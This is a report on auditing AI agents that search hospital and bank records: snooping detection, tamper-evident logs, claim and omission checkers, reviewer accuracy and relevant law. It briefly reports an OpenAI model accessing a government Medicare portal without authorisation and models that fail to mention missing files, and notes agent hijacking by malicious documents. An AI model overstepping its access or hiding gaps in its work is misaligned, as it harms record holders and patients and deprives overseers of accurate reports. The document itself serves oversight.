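Most misuse of records involves someone with a valid login looking up a person they have no reason to look up, such as a neighbour, a colleague or a celebrity. Reviewers can search the log for these lookups in several ways.

One way to check an access is to compare it with the treatment relationships in the record system. If a patient has an appointment with a doctor, that explains why the doctor opened the chart. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, used links like this to explain over 94% of accesses in a log from the University of Michigan Health System. Most of the rest were probably legitimate too, since hospitals don't record every reason for opening a chart. A bank could compare each access with the employee's client portfolio or the list of people working on a deal.

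Another method is to train a model on cases that privacy officers have already judged. Boxwala, Kim and colleagues (2011) did this with 1,291 accesses in *Using Statistical and Machine Learning to Help Institutions Detect Suspicious Access to Electronic Health Records*. Their two models had AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.95. The models also detected 76% and 79% of 58 accesses that an investigation had separately confirmed as improper. A simpler baseline method, which had seemed to do well on the first set, detected none of them.

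These figures are encouraging, but the institution had already found the 58 cases, and snooping that nobody notices may be harder to detect. If a hospital's staff open 100,000 charts a day and a model flags 1% of the proper accesses, privacy officers will also get about 1,000 false alarms a day. There seem to be no comparable published figures for banks or for people who snoop through an AI agent.

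Random sampling is simple but finds little when misuse is rare. Suppose staff give an agent 100,000 tasks in a month, 20 of them improper, and a reviewer checks 500 at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one improper task is

1 − (1 − 500 / 100,000)²⁰ = 0.095

or about 10%. Now suppose treatment relationships explain 94,000 of the tasks, and all 20 improper ones are among the other 6,000. If the reviewer draws the 500 from those, the chance rises to 82%. A small random sample of the explained tasks is still worthwhile, because a doctor can have an appointment with a patient and still look up something irrelevant to it.

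### Why agents upset the usual baselines

Reviewers also look for unusual volume, but this method doesn't work for agents. Suppose a hospital flags anyone who opens more than 200 notes in an hour, because no person reads that fast. An agent that read a 400-note chart in 40 seconds, about as long as Scout takes to answer, would set off the alarm with the first question it answered. That is a rate of 36,000 notes an hour, and if the hospital raised the limit enough to allow it, a person who copied thousands of notes would go unnoticed.

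Separate limits for people and agents help if the log shows which of them made each search, which it can't do when an agent uses a doctor's login. Even with separate limits, an agent can make snooping look more normal. A nurse who was curious about a neighbour used to have to click through a dozen screens, but can now ask an agent one question, and the agent will make much the same searches as it does for a legitimate question.

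Hospitals should therefore count the patients each person asks about rather than the notes the agent reads, and check the treatment relationship for every task. The prompt is also useful evidence. For example, "summarise this patient's divorce and drinking" is hard to justify as preparation for a knee operation.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests comparing an agent's behaviour with a learned baseline, such as which tools it normally calls and in what order. This should help detect an agent that a malicious document has hijacked, but it won't do much to catch a nurse who looks up records out of curiosity, because the nurse's agent behaves normally.

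A baseline also needs frequent updating while an institution is introducing an agent. Duke's figures imply that Scout handled about 90 tasks a day before 9 July 2026 and about 1,850 a day in the four weeks after, when many more staff had access. A limit on total volume based on spring usage would have been useless by August.

### The Australian Medicare statistics portal

An institution may also have to investigate someone else's agent, as Australia did after an OpenAI model retrieved non-public files from a government statistics portal covering Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The model retrieved the files on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered this in August and told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 84 days after the retrieval.

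Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal* reports that the portal holds non-sensitive statistics, such as spending data. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence so far that the agent had accessed personal information. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had reached individual patient or client records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

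OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September. It said its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation, and that it should have handled its response better. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later drew on emails and texts that revealed delays and worries in Canberra.

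A hospital or bank that runs its own agent can log the prompt, the searches and the answer. When the agent belongs to an outside developer, as in this case, the institution can log only the requests that reach its systems, and the developer holds the rest of the evidence. OpenAI did not discover the access until August and did not report it until 10 September. Better logs at the developer might lead to faster discovery, but only a reporting rule or a contract would reliably shorten the time between discovery and report.

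On 24 July, after the access but before OpenAI reported it, the Australian Signals Directorate published advice on agents. ASD (2026) tells organisations to log agents' actions and outcomes, set alerts for unauthorised behaviour, and be able to stop an agent partway through a task. The advice is sound for an organisation's own agents, but an agency can't log the reasoning of an agent it doesn't run or switch that agent off. It can watch for odd requests to its own systems, and it should keep its request logs long enough to be useful when a warning arrives three months late.

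### The risks of the log itself

A log detailed enough to reconstruct an answer is also a tempting target. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that it may contain the whole task, the model's reasoning, personal data from the records and credential details. Dr Ortiz's entry reveals a patient's drug reaction to anyone who can read the log. At a bank, the prompt alone might reveal a takeover, so the log needs the same information barriers as the deal files.

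HL7 treats AuditEvent records as very sensitive and expects institutions to tightly control access to them. The institution should also record who reads the log. When a patient asks to see who has opened their chart, HL7 would limit the answer to entries about that patient, with some details masked if necessary. This is easier if the system creates a separate entry for each patient, as HL7 recommends. An agent's search across 2,000 patients would then create 2,000 entries for one question, so those entries need a shared task number.

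Audit trails can also become very large. Suppose an agent calls the model five times per task and includes the same 400 notes of 2,000 characters in each call. Saving the full text of every call takes about 4 megabytes per task. At 10,000 tasks, that is 40 gigabytes a day, or nearly 15 terabytes a year. Storing a 100-character reference to each note once per task takes about 0.4 gigabytes a day and leaves far less sensitive text in the log. The full text is more reliable for reconstructing what the model was given, so a reasonable compromise is to keep the full text for a few weeks and the references for as long as the law requires.

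The institution must also stop people and agents from altering the log, because an attacker who takes over an agent could otherwise erase the evidence. Nian and colleagues describe four levels of protection.

| Level | How it works | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| None | The log is an ordinary database table | Anyone who can write to it can change an entry unnoticed |
| Append-only | The system refuses to delete or reorder entries | Someone who controls the system may still be able to alter one |
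| Hash-chained | Each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before | Someone who controls the whole log can recalculate every fingerprint |
| Signed | A digital signature lets outsiders check the entries | Someone who steals the signing key can forge them |

In a hash-chained log, changing one word of entry 500 changes that entry's fingerprint, so it no longer matches the copy stored in entry 501. To hide the change, an attacker has to rewrite every later entry too. The institution can still detect the change if it sends the latest fingerprint to an outside party each hour, because the rewritten chain wouldn't match the outside party's copy.

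HL7 advises that servers generally reject requests to change or delete audit entries. This roughly matches the append-only level, which is probably enough protection against a curious employee but not against a dishonest administrator.

Stronger protection needn't slow the agent down much. Nian and colleagues report that, in tests, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, a delay that a doctor waiting 40 seconds for an answer wouldn't notice.

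None of these levels helps if nobody recorded the event. The record system should therefore keep a log separate from the agent's, and the institution should compare the two. If the record system's log shows that the agent opened nine notes and the agent's log lists only eight, someone should find out why one is missing.

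## How are wrong or incomplete answers caught in daily use?

An audit trail helps a reviewer investigate an answer that someone already suspects, but a doctor who gets a fluent wrong answer may have no reason to suspect it. To look for unreported errors, institutions can automatically check a sample of answers, ask users for ratings, and rely on the person who asked the question to read the answer carefully. All these methods catch wrong statements more easily than missing facts.

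Shah and colleagues counted errors in answers that staff had requested from Stanford's ChatEHR during normal work. ChatEHR consists of fixed automations and a chat tool for asking about one patient's chart, so the results apply only partly to agents that choose their own searches.

### How ChatEHR loads a chart

A user opens ChatEHR inside Epic, which tells ChatEHR who is logged in and which patient's chart is open. The user picks the types of data and a time range, and ChatEHR fetches those records live. Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025) explains that an early version used a database that refreshed every night, which wasn't current enough for clinical decisions.

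If a record is too long for the model to read at once, the software splits it, processes the pieces in parallel model calls, and combines the results. Shah and colleagues report that this works for records of up to 20 million tokens. Most answers take under 20 seconds, and answers about large records take up to 50 seconds.

Loading everything in the chosen range avoids the errors an agent makes when it picks the wrong search, but the user can still choose too short a range. Splitting the record may also cause mistakes, because notes from 2019 and the 2024 note that corrects them might go to different model calls.

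### Rescoring the automations

Stanford has seven automations in routine use, including one that looks for patients who may be suitable for hospice care and another for infections after surgery. Stanford keeps a reference set for each automation and reruns it whenever a model is updated or retired. It also periodically re-extracts some of the same patients' records and compares them with the originals. This can reveal a broken data feed or a change in how staff write notes, even when the model has not changed.

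Clinicians also record whether they agree with an automation's output. Their feedback was positive for 81% of the hospice automation's suggestions, and for 77.9% of suggestions that a surgical patient also be cared for by a medical team. Stanford has no such figure for the automation that picks patients for transfer to a less intensive site, because that automation launched before the hospital collected this feedback consistently.

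These percentages are closer to precision than to recall, because clinicians rate only the patients the automation flags, not those it overlooks. Stanford adds the clinicians' judgements to its reference sets, which keeps the sets current but could gradually fill them with flagged patients. Reviewing a few unflagged patients each month would prevent this.

### Sampling the open chat

Stanford sorts the logged questions into types and checks the answers to a common type, because a reference set can't cover a chat in which users may ask anything. Between 9 September and 1 December 2025, users had 16,427 conversations with ChatEHR. A 10% sample contained 2,387 answers, including 719 summaries, which Stanford checked for unsupported claims.

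It didn't run this check on the other 1,668 answers, which is a significant gap. They include answers to direct questions, such as whether a patient has had chemotherapy recently, which resemble the penicillin question more than summaries do. The sorting is also rough. "Summarize this patient's medical history" counts as a request for a summary, while "What is this patient's medical history?" counts as a question, although the doctor wants the same thing in both cases. When clinicians reviewed 100 of these classifications, they agreed with 69.5% on average.

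### Claim checking step by step

Stanford's method is based on a system that Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, built to check text about a patient against that patient's notes. It has four steps:

1. A language model splits the text into short statements that each contain a single fact.
2. The model does the same to the patient's notes, and the software stores those facts with the date and type of note.
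3. For each statement, the software searches for the most relevant facts in the notes, up to 50 of them.
4. The model compares the statement with those facts and marks it as supported, not supported or not addressed. "Not supported" covers statements that the notes contradict or only partly support.

In one example, an AI summary attributed a 77-year-old man's intubation to worsening septic shock. According to the nursing notes, he was intubated for a procedure, so the checker marked the statement as not supported. The summary also described him as vomiting when he arrived. None of the retrieved facts mentioned this, so the checker marked that statement as "not addressed".

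The first step, splitting text into separate facts, can introduce errors. One summary listed several tests and then several conditions that they had ruled out. The model then stated that a heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eyes, which that test can't show. *FactEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset for testing how well models split clinical notes into facts.

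Stanford's version skips this step. It cuts the summary and the record into 500-character pieces, finds up to 200 similar pieces of the record for each piece of the summary, and prompts Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether they support every relevant fact. If they don't, Gemini writes one or two sentences explaining why, and a second prompt counts the errors in those explanations. Because the explanations are so short, a piece with four errors might add only one or two to the count. The instructions are also strict and count a fact as unsupported if a doctor would need outside knowledge to infer it.

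### What Stanford found

Stanford divides unsupported claims into hallucinations, which have no basis in the retrieved text, and inaccuracies, which contradict it.

| | Pilot, July 2025 | Wider use, September to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | 447 | 719 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Summaries with at most one unsupported claim | 44% | 50% |

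The later sample had 2.33 unsupported claims per summary. If the sample was typical, the total for the twelve weeks was about

719 × 10 × 2.33 = 16,800

This figure covers only summaries, and it counts a note credited to the wrong nurse the same as a wrong drug dose. The second prompt included an instruction to rate the worst harm each summary could cause, from none to death, but Shah and colleagues don't report the ratings, so the 16,800 could include many dangerous errors or very few.

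Staff who reviewed errors from the pilot found that most involved events in the wrong order, confused numbers such as lab values, actions credited to the wrong person, or misunderstood plans, such as tests for a lung problem described as tests for a heart problem. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) similarly found that most errors in 103 summaries were subtle inaccuracies or unsupported inferences, including wrong dates, rather than complete inventions.

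A summary can also give the wrong reason for something that did happen. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries of simulated primary care electronic health*, an AI summary attributed an increase in a patient's diabetes drug to worsening disease. The doctor had increased it because the patient tolerated the starting dose. Someone checking the summary quickly would find the higher dose in the record and probably miss the error.

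### How accurate the checker is

Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on 13,290 statements about 100 patients from MIMIC-III. Three clinicians labelled each statement, which took 1,618 hours in total. On AI-written summaries, VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' consensus on 92.7% of whole sentences and 88.8% of single facts. Pairs of clinicians agreed on 84.7% of the sentences and 88.5% of the facts.

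Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact is better at this than the average clinician, but their comparison gives VeriFact an advantage. A consensus smooths out individual mistakes, so a single clinician would probably also agree with the consensus more often than with another clinician. VeriFact's figures are also the best from 72 combinations of settings, all scored on the same statements.

High agreement doesn't show that the checker catches most errors. If 90% of sentences are supported, a checker that approved every sentence would be right 90% of the time and catch no errors. Clinicians also disagree about which facts are unsupported. Among individual facts that at least one of the three clinicians had marked as not supported, agreement was only 34%, roughly what you would expect if one clinician disagreed with the other two nearly every time.

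The checker also has to search, so it can fail in the same way as the agent it checks. When VeriFact retrieved 5 facts per statement instead of 50, its agreement on single facts fell from 89% to 71%. If the checker doesn't find the note that supports a true claim, it will wrongly report the claim as an error.

The order of the retrieved facts can change VeriFact's verdict. According to one statement it checked, a patient had become confused because he took the sleeping pill Ambien instead of methadone. According to the notes, he had swapped the drugs, but the confusion came from an infection. VeriFact rejected the statement when the facts were sorted by relevance and accepted it when the same facts were sorted by time.

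In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), the checker in the best of four set-ups caught 47 of the 59 test items that contained a hallucination, but only 50.6% of the claims it flagged were real hallucinations. If the same share were real at Stanford, about 1.2 of the 2.33 claims flagged as unsupported per summary would be hallucinations, not counting any the checker missed. This estimate is rough because guidelines are much tidier than patient charts and Stanford uses a different checker, whose accuracy Shah and colleagues don't report.

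Stanford's count is therefore more useful for comparing months or models than as an absolute error rate. Another hospital could make its count more reliable by having clinicians review 100 claims that the checker flagged and 100 that it passed. The hospital could also test a checker on VeriFact's labelled statements, which are available to approved researchers as *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026).

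Cheaper checkers, such as small models trained to judge whether one text follows from another, may not be worth the savings. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), the scores these models gave to summaries of clinical trials had essentially no correlation (−0.06) with the unsupported claims that people had marked.

### What claim checking misses

Some bad answers would pass even a perfect claim checker, because every statement in them matches something in the record.

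- Omissions: An answer that lists two of a patient's three drug reactions contains only true statements.
- Outdated sources: A superseded note still supports the claim "takes warfarin" after a doctor has stopped the drug.
- Wrong patient: If the agent opened the wrong chart and the checker uses the same chart, every claim will be supported.
- Missing context: "Developed a rash after amoxicillin" may be an accurate statement about 2019, but an allergy clinic may have ruled out an allergy in 2022.
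- Errors in the record: Chung and colleagues point out that their system treats the notes as true, and that a mistake can stay in old notes after a doctor has corrected it in a newer one.

Errors already in the record could become a bigger problem for claim checkers as AI writes more of it. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) tests whether an overstated diagnosis in one note carries over into later AI summaries. If a note changes "possible heart failure" to "heart failure", a claim checker that finds the note will approve every summary that repeats the error.

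Some of these problems have simple partial fixes. Software can compare the name and date of birth on each source with those of the patient on the screen. It can also warn the doctor when a newer note mentions the same drug as the one the agent cited. Omissions are harder to catch, because a checker has to look at what the agent left out.

### Finding omissions

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes software that starts with the source text and looks for what a summary has left out. For each source sentence, a language model judges whether it is important enough to include and whether the summary covers it. The software repeats this five times, averages the results, and shows the reviewer the sentences that seem important and missing.

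The method sets the cut-offs for "important" and "missing" using example documents from the hospital. The hospital chooses a target, such as leaving no more than 15% of a document's omissions hidden on average, and the method finds cut-offs that meet it with 95% confidence. This takes at least 19 examples, because 0.85¹⁹ is just under 0.05. The guarantee holds only if future documents resemble the examples, so a hospital that changes its note templates needs to set the cut-offs again.

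| Source text | Average length in sentences | Share shown to the reviewer | Omissions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology findings | 8 | 26% | 90% |
| Conversations between doctors and patients | 52 | 29% | 89% |
| Notes from a hospital stay | 115 | 62% | 90% |
| Records for a discharge summary | 359 | 66% | 91% |

The method works well on short texts, but on a long record the reviewer still has to read 66% of the text, which saves little over reading all of it. Part of the problem seems to be how the study defines an omission. It labeled 61% of the sentences in the discharge records as important and missing from the summary. A summary a tenth as long as its source has to leave most of it out, and few doctors would count everything left out as an error.

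The cost of a check also grows with the length of the record. Bedi and colleagues estimate $0.87 for each set of discharge records. A chart with 400 notes of 30 sentences each would have 12,000 sentences. If the cost rises in proportion, one check would cost about $29, compared with $1.51 for a typical Scout task over a patient's whole history.

A narrow question takes much less work to check. For the penicillin question, software could search every note for the name of every penicillin and for words like "allergy", "rash" and "hives", then compare the results with the notes the agent opened. If nine notes mention amoxicillin and the agent read four, a second model or the doctor can read the other five. This check would miss a misspelled drug name or an unreadable scan, but it doesn't depend on how the agent chose to search.

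### What user ratings show

ChatEHR users can give each answer a thumbs up or down, but only about 5% of users do. Two thirds of the ratings are positive. Among common tasks, the share of positive ratings ranged from 72.6% for summaries of a patient's history to 95.6% for lists of what is delaying a patient's discharge.

As in the Brussels trial, ratings cover only the errors that users notice, and few users report even those. Suppose 200 answers in three months leave out something serious, and doctors notice half of these omissions and report 5% of the ones they notice. The hospital would get 5 reports. It should investigate each one, but it can't conclude from 5 reports that serious omissions are rare.

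Positive ratings are even less informative. When users asked ChatEHR for a summary of a patient's history, 67.3% of ratings were positive, although half of the sampled summaries had at least two unsupported claims. The two figures cover different sets of answers, and some of the claims were probably trivial or wrongly flagged. But many users may also have liked a summary without noticing what was wrong with it. The favourable ratings from Hong Kong's bank trials have the same weakness.

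Asking staff more specific questions should help catch errors. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a tool that drafts notes from recorded visits. A survey asked them about omissions, hallucinations, accidental inclusions and bias, and how much harm each error could cause. They completed it for only 356 of 7,545 notes (4.7%). An institution could get a more representative sample by choosing answers at random and giving staff paid time to check them.

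### How often people notice errors

Hospitals usually make the doctor responsible for checking an answer before using it. Stanford's training video tells ChatEHR users to do this. In a survey, 99 of 114 respondents said the video had prepared them to use the tool, but that doesn't show whether they check its answers.

An experiment by Biro and colleagues suggests that reviewers would miss many errors. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* describes how 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, 4 of which contained planted errors. On average, they missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts. Medical Economics' *pros and cons of ai patient portal messages* reports that all but one of the physicians sent at least one reply with an error in it. According to epocrates, between 13 and 15 of the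 20 failed to deal with the errors properly, so the problem wasn't limited to a few careless readers.

This was a small simulation with invented patients. Doctors might be more careful with their own patients, or less careful at the end of a long shift. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking, and Shah and colleagues expect that users may check less as they get used to AI-written text.

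Human review works much better in some settings. *For the record*, a review of tools that turn speech into clinical notes, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But doctors can check those notes against their memory of what they dictated or heard. When they ask an agent about a chart, it is usually because they haven't read it, so they have nothing to compare the answer with.

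People also often miss omissions even when they are looking for them. Bedi and colleagues had three clinicians compare summaries with the source text and highlight important missing content. Without help, they found 50.4% of the omissions and took an average of 11.4 minutes per review. A doctor who uses an agent to save time is unlikely to spend 11 minutes checking its answer.

### Whether flags and source links help

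In the same study, clinicians who saw CARE's flags highlighted 60.3% of the omissions themselves, a gain that could be due to chance. The total was 79.0% when omissions flagged only by CARE were included, and the reviews took no longer. This is encouraging, but the clinicians may have ignored some of those flags.

The flags may not have improved the final summaries. An automated check found that editing reduced omissions by similar amounts with and without the flags, and clinicians corrected flagged and unflagged hallucinations at similar rates. The study included only 75 reviews by three people, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

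The number of errors that remain depends heavily on how reviewers respond to a checker's flags. Suppose 100 answers contain an error, the checker flags 80 of them, and reviewers would catch a third of all errors without the checker. If they correct every flagged error and catch a third of the rest, about 13 errors remain. If they trust the checker and stop looking for unflagged errors, 20 remain. If they ignore the flags, about 67 remain, the same as with no checker. An institution should therefore measure how many errors remain in the final text as well as how many the checker flags.

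Links to sources should help most with short answers. The typical AI summary in Chung and colleagues' test contained 28 separate facts. At 10 seconds per source, checking them all would take almost five minutes, and most doctors would probably check only a few. An answer to the penicillin question might have only one or two links, which are quick to check, but they don't reveal notes the AI missed.

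ChatEHR's developers plan to link each fact to its exact place in the record. Shah and colleagues also recommend tracking how often users open source documents. If users almost never open them, the hospital can't count on users to catch errors. Frequent opening is a better sign, though it doesn't show how carefully users read.

### Agents that guess or hide gaps

Users are more likely to notice a gap in an answer if the agent points it out, and models differ greatly in how often they do. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and measures their hallucination rate. Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, this is the share it answers wrongly instead of declining to answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports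 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

These rates don't show how often a model is wrong overall. Suppose one model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrong on 59% of the other 5, which is about 3 wrong answers. A model that answers only 25 correctly and guesses wrong on 4% of the other 75 also gives 3. The test also measures recall of facts from training, so it is only loosely relevant to an agent that searches a chart. But an agent whose search fails can likewise either guess or report that it has no answer, and a hospital should use its own records to test which the agent does.

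An agent can also fail to report a problem it ran into. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its new models did this more often than GPT-6 Astra in two tests, for instance by not mentioning that a file was missing. Extra instructions in its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduced the problem. In a hospital, an agent that couldn't open the discharge letters might tell a doctor "no recorded reaction" without mentioning the letters.

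Instructions to the model are worth using in hospitals too. ChatEHR's instructions tell the model not to fill gaps with assumptions, and to explain when information is missing from the data or might fall outside the chosen time range. But a model can fail to follow instructions, so the software should also report failed searches. It already receives an error message when a tool fails or a file won't open, so it can print "2 of 6 searches failed" above the answer, whatever the model writes. This won't help when a search runs normally but uses the wrong term.

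### Checking a bank's exception reports

The experiments on checkers and reviewers all come from health care, so they apply to banks only by analogy. Claim checking should work reasonably well for an exception that a document shows, such as a passport that expired in March. It works less well for a claim that a document is missing, such as an ownership form, because a checker that finds no form might have made the same mistake as the agent. The bank can reduce this risk by giving the checker a complete list of the documents in the file, including unindexed scans.

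Many banks already require a second person to approve a file. If that person starts from the agent's list of exceptions, they will probably check the items on it and pay less attention to what it leaves out. Even in daily use, the bank should therefore have someone review a random sample of files without seeing the agent's list, then compare that person's list with the agent's, as in a silent trial.

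Suppose the bank reviews 50 files a month in this way, at 30 minutes each, for a total of 25 hours. If the agent misses an exception in 10% of files, the reviewers would find about 5 such files a month, provided they catch every exception themselves. If a new document template raised the rate to 20%, they would find about 10. One month with 10 could be chance, but two in a row would be a strong reason to retest the agent. This kind of blind review is the most direct way to measure omissions in daily use, and hospitals can do the same with charts.

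## What does the law require of hospitals?

No US federal law is specifically about AI agents that search patient records, and the EU's AI Act covers only some of them. Hospitals mostly have to apply older rules on privacy, security and medical software. These rules cover access to records in far more detail than the accuracy of an agent's answers, so a hospital could follow them all and still use an agent that misses one drug reaction in five.

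### HIPAA's minimum-necessary rule

HIPAA's Privacy Rule requires a hospital to make "reasonable efforts" to limit patient data to the minimum necessary for the purpose. This applies when the hospital uses records, discloses them, or requests them from another organisation that HIPAA covers (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010). The rule exempts "disclosures to or requests by a health care provider for treatment".

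The treatment exemption doesn't cover a hospital's use of its own records, so the limit still applies when an agent searches the hospital's charts, even though people often say that "minimum necessary doesn't apply to treatment". *Minimum Necessary*, from the US health department (HHS), explains that a hospital must try to limit access to staff who need it for their roles. A hospital's policy can let doctors read the whole chart of a patient they are treating, and an agent helping one of those doctors can reasonably do the same. Giving the agent every other patient's chart as well is much harder to justify.

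HIPAA treats most health information alike. The Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2026) names psychotherapy notes as an exception, because disclosing them usually requires the patient's written authorisation. Therapists keep these notes separate from the rest of the record, and a hospital should leave them out of the index an agent searches. State laws often add protections for other kinds of record.

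An amended Privacy Rule takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) reports that hospitals then have 180 days to comply, until mid-July. They will have 15 days instead of 30 to give patients their records. A patient's right of access covers records that a hospital uses to make decisions about that patient, so it may well cover an agent's saved answers.

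The original proposal for this rule also included a minimum-necessary exception for care coordination and case management, according to Fenwick's *HHS's 2026 Regulatory Agenda*. A hospital should check the final wording before relying on that exception for an agent. The proposed exception concerned work on an individual patient's care, so it wouldn't clearly allow an agent to read other people's charts.

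### The Security Rule

The Security Rule's technical standards, in 45 CFR 164.312, date from 2003, but several fit agents surprisingly well.

| Standard | What it requires | Consequence for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Only people and software programs with access rights can reach patient data | The hospital has to decide what the agent itself may read |
| Unique user identification | Each user has a name or number that the hospital can track | A borrowed login is hard to defend |
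| Audit controls | The hospital must "record and examine" activity in its systems | Someone has to review the logs as well as store them |
| Authentication | The hospital must verify that a person or entity seeking access is the one claimed | The agent has to prove its identity, for instance with a short-lived credential |

HIPAA's audit standard doesn't list what a log must contain, so an entry that shows only that an agent opened a chart might satisfy it. HIPAA also requires hospitals to keep security documentation for six years, but it isn't clear that this documentation includes every raw log.

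In January 2025, HHS proposed a much stricter version of the HIPAA Security Rule. Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027* lists multi-factor login, encryption, vulnerability scanning and better tracking of technology among the proposal's measures. The current rule lets a hospital use an alternative to encryption if it documents a good reason, but the proposal would remove most of that flexibility.

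Hospitals don't have to follow the proposal yet, and may never have to. HHS moved its target for a final rule from May 2026 to July 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). HHS also reclassified the rule as a "long-term action". LeadingAge, an association of aged-care providers, explains that this category is for rules with no action expected within 12 months. Davis Wright Tremaine still thinks the new date suggests that HHS intends to finalise at least part of the rule.

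The EHR Association, which represents vendors, objects in *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) that the proposal would require encryption to meet "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. The objection is fair, but Clark Hill is right that hospitals shouldn't wait, since most of the proposed measures are already good practice.

### Vendor contracts and breach notice

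A vendor that handles patient data for a hospital is a "business associate" under HIPAA, and the hospital needs a contract with it before sharing any data. This includes a vendor that runs the agent's language model on its own servers. The contract must limit what the vendor does with the data and require it to protect the data, report breaches, and, if feasible, return or destroy the data when the contract ends. If the vendor sends charts to another company's model, it needs a similar contract with that company.

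The contract should also specify whether the vendor may keep prompts or train models on them. HIPAA doesn't let a vendor use patient data for its own product development just because the data passes through its servers. Pennic reports that the amended Privacy Rule gives hospitals extra time to update some existing contracts, but a hospital buying an agent now can include these terms from the start.

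The breach rules are in sections 164.400 to 164.414 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2021). A breach is an access, use or disclosure that the Privacy Rule doesn't permit and that compromises the data's security or privacy. The hospital must presume that an impermissible use is a breach unless an exception applies or it can show a low probability that the data was compromised. It has to consider at least four factors:

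- what the data reveals and how easily someone could identify the patient
- who used or received the data
- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it
- how far the hospital has reduced the risk

If the incident is a breach, the hospital must notify patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering it. It must notify HHS at the same time if the breach affects 500 people or more. It must report smaller breaches to HHS within 60 days after the end of the calendar year.

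### Discrimination by decision support tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal funds. A 2024 rule, 45 CFR 92.210, applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include almost any technology that a hospital uses to support clinical decisions. An agent that tells a doctor about drug reactions is probably one of these tools.

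Since 1 May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use factors such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The rule is easier to apply to a risk score with a fixed list of inputs than to an agent, which reads these details in ordinary notes. An agent could also do worse for one group without using any such factor, for example by missing more facts about disabled patients because their charts are longer. A hospital can check for this by comparing recall between groups in its reference set.

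### When record search becomes a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software meant to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device. Congress has exempted some software, including electronic records that work like a paper chart, but the records exemption doesn't cover functions that interpret or analyse records for diagnosis or treatment. An agent that only opens the notes a doctor names is probably exempt, but one that decides whether a rash was a drug reaction is harder to classify.

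Such an agent may qualify for a separate exemption for clinical decision support. The statute sets four conditions for this exemption, though FDA revised its guidance on it in January 2026. The software must not analyse medical images or signals from devices. It must work with medical information and support a health professional's decisions about care. The professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

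Citations help with the last condition unless the answer is "no recorded reaction", in which case the agent would need to list its searches and any records it couldn't open. An agent that calculates a sepsis risk and sends urgent alerts is much more likely to count as a medical device, partly because a doctor has little time to check its reasoning.

### Certified record systems and the Joint Commission

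A separate federal rule covers the developers of certified record systems, such as Epic. Since January 2025, a developer that supplies a predictive tool as part of its certified system has had to show users 31 facts about it, including how the developer tested it and what data it was trained on. The definition of a predictive tool covers some language models. However, a hospital's own agent, like Duke's Scout, isn't supplied by the record system's developer, so nobody has to disclose those facts about it. In December 2025, the federal health IT office proposed dropping the disclosure requirements. A hospital that wants this information should ask for it in the contract.

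The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, issued AI guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. The guidance recommends formal governance, local validation, ongoing monitoring and confidential reporting of safety incidents. It is voluntary, so a hospital that ignores it doesn't automatically lose accreditation. A patient's lawyer may still cite it in court as evidence of what a careful hospital does.

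### Health data under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bans the processing of health data unless an exception applies. One exception covers medical care by staff bound by professional secrecy, so a hospital usually doesn't need a patient's consent to use an agent for treatment. Using the patient's records to train a vendor's model would need a separate legal basis.

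The GDPR is stricter than HIPAA in some ways. Its rule against collecting or using more data than necessary has no exemption for treatment. It also requires personal data to be accurate, so a hospital that saves an agent's false "no drug allergies" to a chart has a privacy problem as well as a clinical one. A hospital that processes health data on a large scale with new technology must normally assess the risks in writing before it starts.

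A hospital must tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. It must also tell patients if the risk is high.

### The EU AI Act

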